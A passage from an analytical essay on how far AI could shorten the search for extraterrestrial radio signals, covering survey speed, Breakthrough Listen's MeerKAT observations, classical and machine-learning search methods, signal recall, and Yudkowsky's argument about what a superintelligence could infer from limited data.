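AI can also reduce the number of experiments researchers need. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models this using the example of a company looking for a drug molecule that binds to a particular protein. A predictive model estimates each molecule's probability of success, and the company tests the most promising first. It stops when a test succeeds, or when the next molecule's chances no longer justify the cost of testing it.

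Suppose that exactly one of ten candidates is genuine and that each test takes six months. The expected number of tests is found by adding up, for each place in the testing order, the probability that the search gets that far. If researchers test the candidates in random order, the sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 and so on down to 0.1, or 5.5 tests, which take 33 months. If an AI has a 50% chance of ranking the genuine candidate first, a 20% chance of ranking it second, and a 10% chance each for third, fourth and fifth, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 2.1 tests, which take about 13 months. A perfect AI would still need one six-month test, so better predictions can speed up this search by at most 5.5 times. Beyond that, only faster testing helps.

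With enough equipment to test all ten candidates at once, the answer would take six months however the AI ranked them, so the AI would save tests but no time. Agrawal and colleagues find that it makes sense to run tests side by side when they are slow and one at a time when they are fast. Better predictions make faster tests more worth investing in, but they warn that without that investment, much of the potential gain from AI may never materialise.

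The model suits drug searches better than SETI. In the model, a positive test is never wrong, but in SETI, interference often looks like a signal. An AI would also have little basis for ranking stars without a confirmed transmitter to learn from. If none of the ten candidates is genuine, ranking them saves no time, because researchers must still run all ten tests, which take five years.

*AI in Science* (2026), a later paper by the same economists, divides research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing them. It multiplies the stages' productivities, so doubling any one of them doubles overall productivity. This is consistent with Amdahl's law, which is about the time stages take. Those times add up, whereas success rates multiply. If twice as many of the candidates tested are good, the same number of tests yields twice as many discoveries.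 However, a success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a search program that already finds 80% of the signals in its data can improve by a factor of at most 1.25.

### Ways around a slow stage

The most ambitious reply is that a superintelligence would redesign the programme to do without the slow stage. A commenter on the critique of *AI 2027* imagined evolution insisting that humans could not, in only 1,000 years, build an aircraft 50,000 times heavier than the largest bird, because evolution takes millions of years. Humans succeeded by using methods other than evolution.

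This reply depends on there being another route to the same result. In SETI, one might be to search old recordings instead of making new ones. Leaving out the 18 years of building and observing would cut the thirty-year search to 12 years, and analysing the data 1,000 times faster would cut it to about 4, a compression factor of 7.5. But this works only if the old recordings can answer the question. Astronomers would still have to observe any relevant stars or frequencies that nobody has recorded. Engineers could choose any design that flew, so the aircraft analogy is weaker for astronomers, who cannot choose what is there to find.

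AI might also get more out of each experiment. The commenter who defended the forecast thought that better judgement could make a fixed amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful. The commenter reasoned that the best researchers at AI companies probably use computing power about ten times as well as typical ones, so an AI that exceeded the best by twice that gap would use it 100 times as well as they do. This assumes that the trend continues well beyond the human range and that today's experiments are wasteful enough to allow it. Telescope searches have less room for such gains, since even a perfect schedule must allow enough time on each star to detect a faint signal.

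Researchers could also replace large experiments with small ones or with simulations. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) accepts that limited computing power and months-long training runs will slow AI research, but notes that better algorithms have repeatedly made both experiments and training more efficient. Small experiments remove the bottleneck only if their results hold at full size. Simulations work only where researchers already know the rules governing what they simulate, as they do for a radio antenna but not for an unknown civilisation.

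Finally, AI could help build more instruments, and faster. This would help a sky survey a great deal, because several telescopes can divide the sky between them. Suppose AI cut the building time in the thirty-year search from six years to one, ten telescopes shared the 12 years of observing, checking took six months, and analysis was almost instant. The search would then take 2.7 years, a compression factor of 11. But this assumes factories, construction crews and whoever approves the sites can all work much faster than they do now.

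MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that delays of a few years would postpone rapid technological progress without preventing it. That may be true of a century of progress across all fields, but a delay matters more to a single programme. If expanding the factories took five years and work on the telescopes couldn't begin until then, the search would take 7.7 years, and the compression factor would fall from 11 to about 4.

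## Collecting the observations

The 12 years of observing in the thirty-year search were an assumption. In a real survey, the time depends on the telescope's collecting area, the noise in its receiver, its field of view (how much sky it sees at once), its bandwidth (the range of frequencies it records at once) and how many hours astronomers get to use it. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, describe a common measure of survey speed that combines most of these:

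B × Ω × φ^(−3/2),

where B is the bandwidth, Ω is the area of sky surveyed and φ is the weakest signal the telescope can detect. A larger collecting area or a quieter receiver lowers φ. If φ falls to a quarter, astronomers can detect the same transmitter from twice as far away, so they cover eight times the volume of space.

Doubling the width of a dish quadruples its collecting area but cuts its field of view to a quarter, so the survey goes only twice as fast. An array of small dishes can combine a large collecting area with a wide field of view. MeerKAT, in South Africa, has 64 dishes, each 13.5 metres wide. Together they have the collecting area of a single 108-metre dish, but their field of view is about 55 times that of the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope at the same frequency.

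Drake's receiver had one channel in 1960. MeerKAT's middle receiver covers 856 megahertz at once, and the SETI computers there split that band into about 540 million channels.

### How much of the search volume astronomers have covered

Wright and colleagues gave the search volume eight dimensions, with these limits:

| Dimension | Range |
|---|---|
| Direction and distance (three dimensions) | Whole sky, out to about 33,000 light-years |
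| Sensitivity | Enough to detect any transmitter of 10 trillion watts or more |
| Frequency | 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz |
| Width of the signal | Up to 20 megahertz |
| Repetition | Continuous to once a year |
| Polarisation | Any |

The planetary radar at the former Arecibo telescope had a strength of roughly ten trillion watts, measured as if it transmitted equally in all directions. The researchers left out a ninth dimension, the way a signal varies, because it is too hard to quantify.

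They calculated that the main radio searches up to 2018 had covered 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of this volume. If the volume were the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have searched about 8,000 litres, enough to fill a small swimming pool. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) quotes an earlier estimate that ranged from 5 × 10⁻²⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, depending on whether transmitters last for 100 years or 3 billion.

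Field of view matters most in this calculation. Two surveys with the Murchison Widefield Array in Australia account for 83% of the total after only a few hours of observing, because they covered hundreds of square degrees of sky. The survey of 692 stars by Enriquez and colleagues accounts for 6%.

The fraction depends heavily on the chosen limits. Doubling the maximum distance makes the whole volume 32 times larger but the searched part only about 8 times larger, so the fraction falls to about a quarter of its previous value. In *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021), Houston, Siemion and Croft object that the measure leaves out how likely a signal is in each part of the volume and gives too much weight to high frequencies. Wright and colleagues note that most of the volume is empty space between stars, and that astronomers would need to search all of it only if they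 wanted to prove that there are no transmitters.

Later surveys have added to the total, but not enough to change the conclusion. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) describes a search of the entire visible sky between 50 and 86 megahertz, using 30 seconds of data from an array in California. If the sensitivity given in the paper is the detection limit, Wright and colleagues' formulas give this search about three-quarters of the volume of the whole 692-star survey, enough to raise the 2018 total by about 5%. This calculation rests on the generous assumption that both searches would have noticed signals up to 20 megahertz wide.

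Even a millionfold increase would leave the fraction below one part in 100 billion, so covering the whole volume is unrealistic with or without AI. A list of stars is a more useful target.

### Breakthrough Listen

SETI had little money before Breakthrough Listen. The Allen Telescope Array, planned as 350 dishes, had stalled at 42, according to Supercluster's *What Has SETI's Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?*. Breakthrough Listen had about $10 million a year. *Target Selection of Nearby Stars and Galaxies* (Isaacson and colleagues, 2017) lists its first targets as the 60 nearest stars, 1,649 others and 123 galaxies, a step towards observing a million stars.

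MacMahon and Czech divide the programme's first decade into three periods. From 2016 to 2019 it relied on its own recorders at Green Bank and Parkes. The Green Bank recorder could capture up to 86 terabytes an hour. Two surveys, of 692 and 1,327 stars, took about 1,445 hours, or roughly an hour per star. From 2020 to 2023 the programme expanded to partner telescopes in Europe.

Since 2023 it has mostly collected data during other astronomers' observations. At MeerKAT and the Very Large Array in New Mexico, its computers receive a copy of the telescope's data over the observatory's network. At MeerKAT they combine the signals from the dishes to form 64 beams, each aimed at a different star in the field of view, and record for 290 seconds. This averages less than five seconds of telescope time per star, although each recording covers only one frequency band.

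The MeerKAT system processed about 73,500 beams in the year to mid-2023, 386,200 the next year and 436,700 the year after. The totals in *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* imply between 600,000 and 700,000 in the year to mid-2026. Of about 1.5 million beams in all, 1.2 million lasted long enough to be useful. They covered only about 360,000 different objects, because MeerKAT often returns to the same fields.

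In March 2026, Breakthrough Listen held 31 petabytes of data, which took up about three-quarters of its roughly 42 petabytes of storage across seven systems. Its main data centre, in Berkeley, had filled 15 of its 16 petabytes.

### One pass through MeerKAT's list

The MeerKAT survey now adds about 29,000 new stars a month from a list of about 32 million. At that rate, one pass through the list would take about 92 years, even with instant analysis of the results.

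This figure is rough. MeerKAT can observe only 26.4 million of the stars, according to *MeerKAT Target Selection* (Czech, Isaacson and colleagues, 2021), which reduces the time to 76 years. But the calculation counts a star as finished after one observation in one frequency band. Covering all of MeerKAT's frequencies requires at least four receiver settings, which raises the time to about 300 years.

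It also assumes that the survey will keep observing new stars at the same rate, even though other astronomers decide where the telescope points. One project plans to spend up to 3,424 hours on a single field that contains 183 of the listed stars. Before the survey started, Czech, Isaacson and colleagues predicted that it could observe 453,000 stars in six months. By mid-2026, about four years after it began, the survey had not reached that number.

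The telescope itself could go much faster. The beams from the latest year amount to only about 34 days of recording. These are the times for one pass under different assumptions:

| How the survey runs | Time for one pass |
|---|---|
| Current rate, all 32 million stars | 92 years |
| Current rate, the 26.4 million visible stars | 76 years |
| Ten times as many beams, new stars at ten times the rate | 7.6 years |
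| 64 beams, recording new stars without a break | 3.8 years |
| A beam for every listed star in view, recording without a break | About 4 months |

The last two rows exclude the time needed to move and calibrate the telescope, and they would require every other project to give up its observing time. The last row also requires about 760 beams for an average field and many more for crowded ones.

The number of beams depends mainly on computing. In the 2021 simulations, more than 99% of the fields contained more than 64 listed stars, so extra beams would rarely lack a star to observe. Processing speed at the telescope also limits recording time, because the computers must clear one recording before they have room for another. The 2021 plan had two banks of computers, each taking 15 minutes to process a five-minute recording, so together they could record half the time, whereas instant processing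 would have let them record continuously.

New telescopes could shorten the pass even if MeerKAT's system stayed the same. The Square Kilometre Array (SKA), a much larger instrument, is under construction in South Africa and Australia. If it added stars at ten times MeerKAT's current rate, one pass would take 7.6 years. If the SKA were not available for five years and MeerKAT continued at its current rate until then, the pass would take about 12 years in total.

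### Deleted data and intermittent signals

With its middle receiver, MeerKAT produces about 1.75 terabits of raw data a second, or about 19 petabytes a day, which would fill Breakthrough Listen's entire storage in just over two days. The programme's system therefore searches each recording, saves a small piece of raw data around each signal it flags, and discards nearly everything else. In frequency ranges with heavy interference, it limits how much it saves. At Green Bank, the programme also deleted most raw recordings after making spectrograms from them.

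Astronomers can still search the spectrograms with new algorithms. But if a signal at MeerKAT drifted too fast for the search program or had an unexpected form, the system probably saved no data from it. A superintelligence with a better algorithm would need to observe the star again, and the transmitter might have stopped by then.

Signals that come and go also take much more observing time to detect. A five-minute observation is enough for a signal that repeats at least every five minutes, but Wright and colleagues calculate that a signal that repeats daily requires 288 such observations. MeerKAT would need about 1,100 years of continuous recording to observe each of the 26.4 million stars for a full day with 64 beams, or about 95 years with a beam for every listed star in view.

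Houston, Siemion and Croft argue that intermittent reception is much more likely than continuous reception because it takes less energy. The best-known possible intermittent signal is the Wow! signal, a strong narrowband signal that a telescope in Ohio recorded in 1977 and nobody has detected since. It may have been spurious, or astronomers may not have watched for long enough to see it repeat.

MeerKAT has observed each object just over three times on average. If a transmitter is detectable at random 1% of the time, three observations have about a 3% chance of catching it. A 95% chance takes about 300 observations. An array that covers the whole sky could watch every visible star at once, but current all-sky arrays can detect only very strong signals.

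### Uncounted stars and other people's archives

Astronomers have already observed many more stars than they set out to, because a telescope pointed at one star can also pick up signals from others in its field of view. A count based on the Gaia space telescope's catalogue found 288,315 stars in Breakthrough Listen's early surveys. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (Mason, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) raised this to an estimated 6,182,364 stars in 1,229 pointings, using a model of the galaxy to include stars too faint or distant for the catalogue.

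This is a 21-fold increase without new observations. It also gives a tighter limit on how common transmitters are. If a search of n stars finds nothing, with 95% confidence no more than about 3/n of them have a detectable transmitter. Mason and colleagues estimated that the surveys covered about 301,000 stars within 8,000 light-years, so at most one in 100,000 has one. But this limit applies only to transmitters that are always on and at least 5,000 times as strong as Arecibo's radar, because most of the added stars are so far away that the surveys would have missed anything weaker. For transmitters ten times as strong as the radar, the model gives fewer stars than the catalogue because it undercounts stars near the Sun.

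The recount also leaves the fraction of the search volume unchanged, because Wright and colleagues count space rather than stars. For MeerKAT's list, the recount suggests a faster but less sensitive search. MeerKAT already forms an extra beam that covers the whole field at about an eighth of the sensitivity, so it has observed every star in the fields it has visited at that lower sensitivity. The 76-year figure is therefore too high for very powerful transmitters, but it still applies to the more sensitive search for which astronomers drew up the list.

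Astronomers can also save telescope time by searching data collected for other purposes. The Royal Astronomical Society's *Could alien signals be hiding on a different radio channel?* (2026) publicised the first SETI search with ALMA, an array in Chile that works at much higher frequencies than most SETI surveys. *Conducting High Frequency Radio SETI Searches using ALMA* (Mason, Garrett and colleagues, 2024) describes how astronomers took recordings from a 2017 study of star-forming clouds and searched the sky around four bright objects that the original team had used for calibration. They found no signals from the 28 stars in those areas.

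The search needed no new observations and covered frequencies that SETI had barely touched, but it was very small. It used two narrow windows covering about 0.01% of ALMA's frequency range. Even at the nearest star, it could have detected only a transmitter about 70,000 times as strong as Arecibo's radar. Each field of view was nearly 5,000 times smaller than MeerKAT's, and the frequency channels were about 30,000 hertz wide, so noise could easily hide a signal one hertz wide. Searching more of the archive would help, but many of these limits come from the telescope or how the original team recorded the data.

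Sky surveys cover far more stars. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* used every available round of a Very Large Array survey. After the astronomers set aside known natural sources, they had no more detections left than chance would produce. But such surveys average over too many frequencies to reveal most faint narrowband signals.

### What AI could change

Choosing targets better would help only modestly. MeerKAT's software already prioritizes the stars it has observed least, and then the nearest. An AI that knew other projects' plans could postpone stars that will come into view often. But the system already points 29,000 of the 50,000 to 57,000 beams it processes each month at new stars, so perfect choices could at most double the rate at which it observes new ones. A pass would still take nearly 40 years.

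Better software for running the survey could do more. Breakthrough Listen's engineers credit better automation for much of the fivefold rise in beams between the first year and the second. An AI could find further improvements, form more beams with the same computers and make better choices about which raw data to keep. Together, these changes might cut the 76 years to ten or fewer. That would still depend on other astronomers pointing the telescope at enough different parts of the sky. An AI could propose a better observing schedule, but the observatory would have to agree to it.

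Larger gains would require more instruments. AI could design cheaper dishes and receivers and perhaps speed up their construction. But the Allen Telescope Array stalled for lack of money, and a better design would solve that problem only if it were much cheaper. AI also could not recover deleted recordings or shorten the wait for an intermittent signal.

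## Sifting the data already collected

Searching an archive takes no telescope time, so its pace depends only on the computers, the search method and the people who check the results. AI should therefore be able to save more time here than in observing. In Scientific American's *Will an AI Be the First to Discover Alien Life?* (2023), the astronomer Sofia Sheikh says that the difficult part of SETI is telling human signals from any others, and that getting data is no longer the biggest challenge.

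Every search method starts with far more data than anyone could look at and automatically discards nearly all of it. A good method leaves people little to check and discards few real signals.

### The classical search

Most of Breakthrough Listen's searches have used a program called turboSETI. A signal too faint to notice at any one moment in a spectrogram stands out if the program adds up the power along the signal's slanted path. The slant is not known in advance, so the program tries many drift rates up to a limit, reusing partial sums to save work. It records a hit wherever the total exceeds a threshold, usually ten times the noise. It ignores signals that do not drift, because their source is probably on the ground. It then applies the ON/OFF test, and astronomers look at plots of whatever is left.

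Barrett, Tremblay and colleagues (2025), in *Breakthrough Listen: A Technosignature Search Around 27 Eclipsing Exoplanets*, applied these steps to archived recordings from the Parkes telescope. They chose confirmed and possible planets that had passed behind their stars, or emerged, around the time of the observation. A transmission from such a planet should stop while the star blocks it. The 20 terabytes of data produced 1,954,880 hits, of which 14,639, or about one in 134, passed the ON/OFF test. The astronomers inspected a plot of each one and attributed them all to human technology. The number was large partly because they had not first removed the frequencies with known interference, which make up about a quarter of the receiver's range.

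These recordings came from only 12.5 hours of observing. If each plot took ten seconds to judge, inspecting them all would have taken about 41 hours, more than three times as long as the observing.

The search also loses signals. *Technosignature Search of 97 Nearby Galaxies* (Choza, Bautista and colleagues, 2023) measured some of the losses with injection tests. Breakthrough Listen's spectrograms have frequency channels 2.79 hertz wide and time steps of about 18 seconds. A signal that drifts faster than about 0.15 hertz per second spreads its power across more than one channel during a single step. At 4 hertz per second, the limit in many of these searches, it crosses about 26 channels, and each receives only about 4% of the power.

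Choza and colleagues also found that turboSETI overestimates the noise by a factor of about 3.3, so a signal-to-noise threshold of 10 is really a threshold of about 33. To be detected, a transmitter has to be about 3.3 times as strong as earlier studies assumed. For a transmitter of a given strength, the search therefore covers only about a sixth of the volume of space those studies assumed.

### Learning from artificial signals

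*A deep-learning search for technosignatures of 820 nearby stars* (Ma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) applied machine learning to 120 terabytes of recordings from the Green Bank Telescope. Other astronomers had already searched most of these recordings with turboSETI. Ma and colleagues cut the recordings into about 115 million overlapping snippets, each about 11 kilohertz wide and covering all six ON and OFF scans.

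The researchers used an autoencoder, a type of neural network, to reduce each spectrogram to eight numbers. They trained it to reconstruct the original from those numbers, so it learned to keep the features that mattered most. The training data consisted of hundreds of thousands of snippets, many with artificial signals added. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then used the eight numbers to classify whether a signal appeared only in the ON scans. On simulated test data, the whole system had a recall of 98.5%.

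On the real recordings it flagged 2,917,789 snippets. The researchers discarded the most crowded frequencies and kept only snippets the system rated at least 90% likely to be a signal, which left 20,515. Ma looked through these by hand and picked out eight promising signals from the directions of five stars. The earlier turboSETI searches had not reported any of them. The astronomers observed the five stars again and found nothing similar. In an article for The Conversation, members of the team wrote that the eight were most likely unusual interference.

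This method can also miss signals. The researchers estimate that its sensitivity falls from about 80% for signals drifting at 6 hertz per second to about 25% at 10, partly because the training data contained few fast-drifting signals. They also averaged frequency channels in groups of eight to make the network faster and easier to train, which cuts the signal-to-noise ratio of a signal that fits in one channel by a factor of about 2.8.

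It is also unclear how much of the gain came from machine learning. Margot, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Search for Technosignatures Around 11,680 Stars with the Green Bank Telescope*, report that their classical program, developed at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), also detects Ma's signals. The signals show that turboSETI could be improved on, but not that this required AI. Margot told Scientific American that machine learning was "not a panacea" and that classical algorithms remained excellent at picking out candidates.

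### Grouping interference and looking for anomalies

Another approach is to learn what interference looks like and remove it. Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues did this with a method called GLOBULAR in *Anomaly Detection and Radio-frequency Interference Classification with Unsupervised Learning* (2024). They started with 1,917,903 hits from Choza's search of nearby galaxies and described each with 13 numbers, such as frequency, drift rate, strength and width. A clustering program then grouped similar hits. Large groups are probably common kinds of interference, so the researchers discarded them and kept the hits that fitted no group. To avoid discarding the signals they were looking for, they added artificial ones to the data and kept any group that contained them.

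After eight rounds, the number of hits had fallen by 93.1%, to about 133,000. The number that passed the ON/OFF test fell from 288 to two, and neither looked like a technosignature. But recall also fell, from 86 of 100 separate artificial signals with turboSETI alone to 69 with turboSETI and GLOBULAR together.

That trade-off makes more sense for large surveys. At ten seconds a plot, inspecting all 288 would take 48 minutes, so the time saved hardly justifies losing a fifth of the signals that turboSETI would have found. On the Parkes survey, the same reduction would have left about 100 plots instead of 14,639 and saved about a week of work.

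Pardo, Poznanski and colleagues (2025), in *Using anomaly detection to search for technosignatures in Breakthrough Listen observations*, avoided turboSETI because it works best on signals that form straight lines. They cut recordings of several hundred nearby stars into about 100 billion snippets, each 220 hertz wide and covering all six scans. For each snippet, they compared every pair of scans, which gave 15 numbers, and used a program to turn these into a position on a two-dimensional map. They ran simulated signals through the same steps to learn where on the map a signal present only in the ON scans would land. About a million snippets landed there.

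A million snippets were still too many to inspect. The researchers dropped the noisiest 5% of the recordings, which contained 65% of the remaining snippets. They ranked the rest by how quiet the surrounding frequencies were and how closely the ON scans resembled one another. About 22% of the snippets that scored best on both measures passed a quick visual check, compared with less than 3% of a random sample. The researchers inspected about 20,000 snippets in total, looked more closely at about 2,000 of them, and rejected every one.

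The researchers made few assumptions about the signal's shape, but the narrow snippets limit how fast a signal can drift and still be detected. A signal drifting at more than about 0.7 hertz per second leaves a 220-hertz window within a single five-minute scan. They also accept that they could have thrown away a real signal along with the noisiest recordings.

Painter and colleagues searched recordings of 2,623 stars using a statistical method that does not involve machine learning. The method flagged 14,168 narrow blocks of frequencies that seemed to contain a signal only in the ON scans. The team found no compelling candidate among these blocks.

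| Search | What went in | Left after automatic filters | Left after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues (turboSETI) | 1,954,880 hits | 14,639 | None |
| Ma and colleagues (autoencoder and random forest) | 115 million snippets | 20,515 | 8, none seen again |
| Jacobson-Bell and colleagues (GLOBULAR) | 1,917,903 hits | 2 | None |
| Pardo and colleagues (anomaly detection) | About 100 billion snippets | About 20,000, including random samples | None |
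| Painter and colleagues (statistical method) | Recordings of 2,623 stars | 14,168 | None |

### Inspection by eye

All of these methods except GLOBULAR left between about 14,000 and 21,000 items, although they started with very different amounts of data. This is probably because astronomers set their filters to leave about as many pictures as they can look at. Pardo and colleagues say the number of false positives they could examine by hand limited their search.

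At ten seconds each, a person would need about 56 hours to inspect 20,000 pictures. An AI that inspected them instantly would save a week or two of work per survey, which is useful but far less than decades. It could help more by making such strict filters unnecessary. Checking all 2.9 million snippets that Ma's system first flagged would take a person about 8,100 hours, or four years of full-time work. With enough computers, an AI could check them in days, and it might find a real signal among the 99% that the later filters removed.

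Breakthrough Listen is still measuring how well language models do this job. Croft expects a layered system in which programs that need little computing power check all the data, and models that need much more check only what those programs select. Any signal the first programs miss would still go undetected.

The automatic steps already take much less calendar time than the observing. Pardo's analysis used hundreds of thousands of hours of processor time, including the time to download and prepare the data. A thousand processors could do 300,000 hours of this work in less than two weeks.

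### Searching while the telescope observes

The longest delay often comes between recording a signal and noticing it. The Green Bank Telescope recorded Ma's eight signals between May and December 2016, but astronomers did not observe those stars again until May 2022. A transmitter could have stopped at any time in between. If a program had flagged the signals on the day they arrived, astronomers could have looked again the same week, and a failure to find them would have been stronger evidence against a transmitter.

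The Allen Telescope Array now has a program that works this quickly, although it looks for fast radio bursts. Gas between the stars delays a burst's lower frequencies, so the burst arrives spread out in time. Classical searches try many corrections for the delay before looking for a burst. The new detector, a neural network, recognises bursts without this step and without first removing interference. MacMahon and Czech report that it handles about 100 gigabits of data per second and runs 150 times faster than required. Researchers tested it live on bright pulses from the Crab pulsar and on recordings of a known source of bursts.

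The extra speed leaves room for a larger network, more beams or a search for other kinds of signal, though it can't shorten an observation. At 150 times the speed of observing, a program could also search a year of similar archived recordings in about two and a half days, if the disks could supply them fast enough.

Some telescopes, such as MeerKAT, discard most of their raw data, so live detection also determines which recordings are kept. Croft recommends keeping a small sample of the rejected data too, so researchers can later find out what the program missed.

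### SETI@home

SETI@home had plenty of computing power but not enough of the other work a search needs. The project recorded data at the Arecibo telescope during other astronomers' observations and sent it over the internet to volunteers, whose home computers searched it when idle. According to *Status of the UC-Berkeley SETI Efforts* (2011), it began on 17 May 1999 and covered only 2.5 megahertz, one-eightieth of the range of a sister project that used the same receiver. In return, it was about ten times as sensitive and looked for more kinds of signal.

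The volunteers' computers had enough processing power for a much more thorough search than turboSETI makes. They tried drift rates of up to 100 hertz per second in either direction. For each rate, they corrected the raw data before measuring the power at each frequency (Korpela 2025, *SETI@home: Data Acquisition and Front-End Processing*). This keeps a drifting signal in a single channel and avoids the smearing that weakens fast-drifting signals in Breakthrough Listen's spectrograms.

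More than 100,000 home computers produced about 12 billion detections. The project's team then had to remove the interference and look for groups of detections, sometimes years apart, that could have come from the same source. *SETI@home: Data Analysis and Findings* (Anderson, 2025) describes how the team used artificial signals to develop this stage, ranked the groups and examined the best by hand. They selected a few hundred, and astronomers have been observing those parts of the sky again with FAST, a 500-metre telescope in China.

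SETI@home took 26 years, from its launch in 1999 to its final papers in 2025. *Candidate Identification and Interference Removal in SETI@home* (Korpela, Cobb and colleagues, 2011) reports that volunteers had made more than 4.2 billion detections by 2011. The team was still building the software to remove interference. A capable AI might have finished that software sooner, whereas more home computers would not have helped. If it had done so in 2011, astronomers could have had a first list of candidates 14 years earlier.

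That list would have been weaker than the final one, because the team was looking for signals that persisted over many years and would have had less data. But astronomers could have checked it with Arecibo itself before the telescope collapsed in 2020. AI could plausibly have cut this delay by a decade or more, although the earlier list might have contained only false alarms.

### A faster search of the Hubble archive

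The clearest case of AI shortening an archive search comes from images of galaxies. In 2025 David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency used a program called AnomalyMatch to search about 100 million small images in the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. The program learned from a small number of labelled images, ranked the others by how unusual they looked, and improved as the astronomers corrected its choices. It searched the entire archive in two to three days. The astronomers identified more than 1,300 unusual objects, over 800 of them previously undocumented. The new finds included 86 possible gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them, and 417 merging or interacting galaxies.

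At ten seconds an image, one person would have needed about 140 working years to look at them all. Nobody would have done the work that way, so 140 years is not the time AI saved. Astronomers might have recruited volunteers, searched only the likeliest images or not searched at all. Still, AI quickly searched an archive that had been available for years but was impractical to search in full.

Like Zhang's search for fast radio bursts, this search was easier than one for alien signals because astronomers already knew that such objects exist. They could also often recognise a find from the image alone, whereas confirming an alien signal would require another observation.

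### Whether a signal is already in the archive

Croft's suggestion that Breakthrough Listen's archive may already contain a real signal depends on how much the earlier searches missed. They did miss things that resemble signals. The turboSETI searches did not report Ma's eight candidates, and Pardo's filters removed all eight before anyone could inspect them. Two failed the first filter, three came from the noisiest recordings, and three ranked highly but below the cutoff. According to Croft, Painter's method recovered five of the eight and found some new candidates. If each method caught nearly everything, their lists should overlap much more.

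Zhang's neural network found 72 fast radio bursts that a classical search had missed. According to *The Promise of Data Science for the Technosignatures Field* (2019), the earlier search, which used a standard algorithm, had found only 21 in the same recordings, or at most 23% of the total.

In an injection test, Margot and colleagues added 10,000 artificial signals to raw recordings from Green Bank and searched the same files in two ways. The UCLA program recovered 94.0% of the signals, and 98.7% of those outside the frequencies with dense interference. An imitation of Breakthrough Listen's method, which used turboSETI, recovered about 6%.

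A search with a recall of 6% could easily miss a signal. If there were a 1% chance that the data contained a signal of the kind injected, finding nothing would lower that chance only to 0.94%. With a recall of 94%, finding nothing would lower it to about 0.06%.

But the 6% depends heavily on which signals Margot and colleagues injected. The signals were fairly faint, about 20 times the noise when the UCLA program recovered them, and their drift rates were spread evenly up to 8.86 hertz per second. To pass a threshold of ten times the noise, such a signal must keep about half its strength. In Breakthrough Listen's spectrograms, it does so only if it drifts at less than about 0.3 hertz per second, and only about 3.5% of the injected signals drifted that slowly. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from smearing.

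Signals from real transmitters might drift more slowly. Choza and colleagues cite a simulation of planets around other stars in which 99% of signals near 1.1 gigahertz would drift at less than 0.55 hertz per second. If drift rates were spread evenly up to that limit, over half of the signals would keep at least half their strength. Margot and colleagues chose a wider range to allow for the motions of most known planets. But many known planets orbit close to their stars, because such planets are easier to find, and signals from those planets would drift unusually fast.

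Breakthrough Listen's researchers have responded to an earlier version of the criticism. In *A Search for Technosignatures Around 31 Sun-like Stars*, Margot, Pinchuk and colleagues (2020) measured how smearing weakens signals in simulated data without noise. Choza and colleagues at Breakthrough Listen confirmed the effect in real data. When they injected 640 signals a thousand times as strong as the noise, turboSETI recovered all of them but measured the fast-drifting ones as much weaker than they were. This is consistent with the 6%, because a strong enough signal can pass the threshold even when badly smeared. Together the tests suggest that Breakthrough Listen's searches were good at finding strong signals but poor at finding faint ones that drifted quickly.

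Those faint signals are also the hardest to recover from the archive. Breakthrough Listen combined 51 consecutive spectra into each time step before storing its spectrograms, and deleted most of the raw recordings, so the smearing is now part of the data. A new program could add the neighbouring channels back together, but it would also add their noise. A signal drifting at 4 hertz per second would then keep about a fifth of its original strength relative to the noise, compared with 4% using turboSETI. No algorithm can fully undo the smearing without the raw data.

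The main evidence against Croft's suggestion is that no new method has yet produced a candidate that anyone could confirm. Methods can produce different lists of candidates even when there is no real signal, because each can let different interference through. Ma's signals did not reappear, and the other new searches found nothing to follow up. The recordings that several methods have searched are therefore unlikely to contain undetected signals that are strong, steady and slowly drifting.

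These failures are weaker evidence about other kinds of signal. The new methods search in different ways, but they all looked for a narrow signal that was present in every ON scan and absent from every OFF scan. A transmission that lasted only ten minutes would have failed that test, however strong it was. The archive could still contain one, but astronomers would find it hard to distinguish from a burst of interference.

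## How much can be learned from a fixed set of data

Astronomers have mostly searched their archives for the kinds of signal that people thought of and computers could search for. A superintelligence could think of many more kinds, so it might find signals in the same recordings that existing programs miss. But any fixed set of data limits what any mind can learn from it, and for some signals a very simple program already reaches that limit.

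### The falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued in the short story *That Alien Message* that people use only a tiny part of the information in their data. In the story, the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's ability. One day the stars begin to brighten and dim, one star each second, spelling out binary digits. They stop after about seven weeks, having sent a grid of 4,194,304 bits, about as much data as a small photograph, and they send another grid every ten years. Scientists work out that the first grid shows objects in a space with five dimensions. The third reveals how the objects accelerate, which forces a major revision of their theory, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they predicted. The people in the story represent a superintelligence, and the slow-witted aliens who sent the message represent humans.

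Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one.

Yudkowsky accepts that the data limits how much can be learned, since one bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty bits can therefore pick out one theory from about a million equally likely ones, and a photograph contains millions of bits. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every theory a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight and updates on each bit. Nobody could carry it out, because it needs unlimited computing power, but he thinks humans fall so far short of it that the limit set by the data hardly matters.

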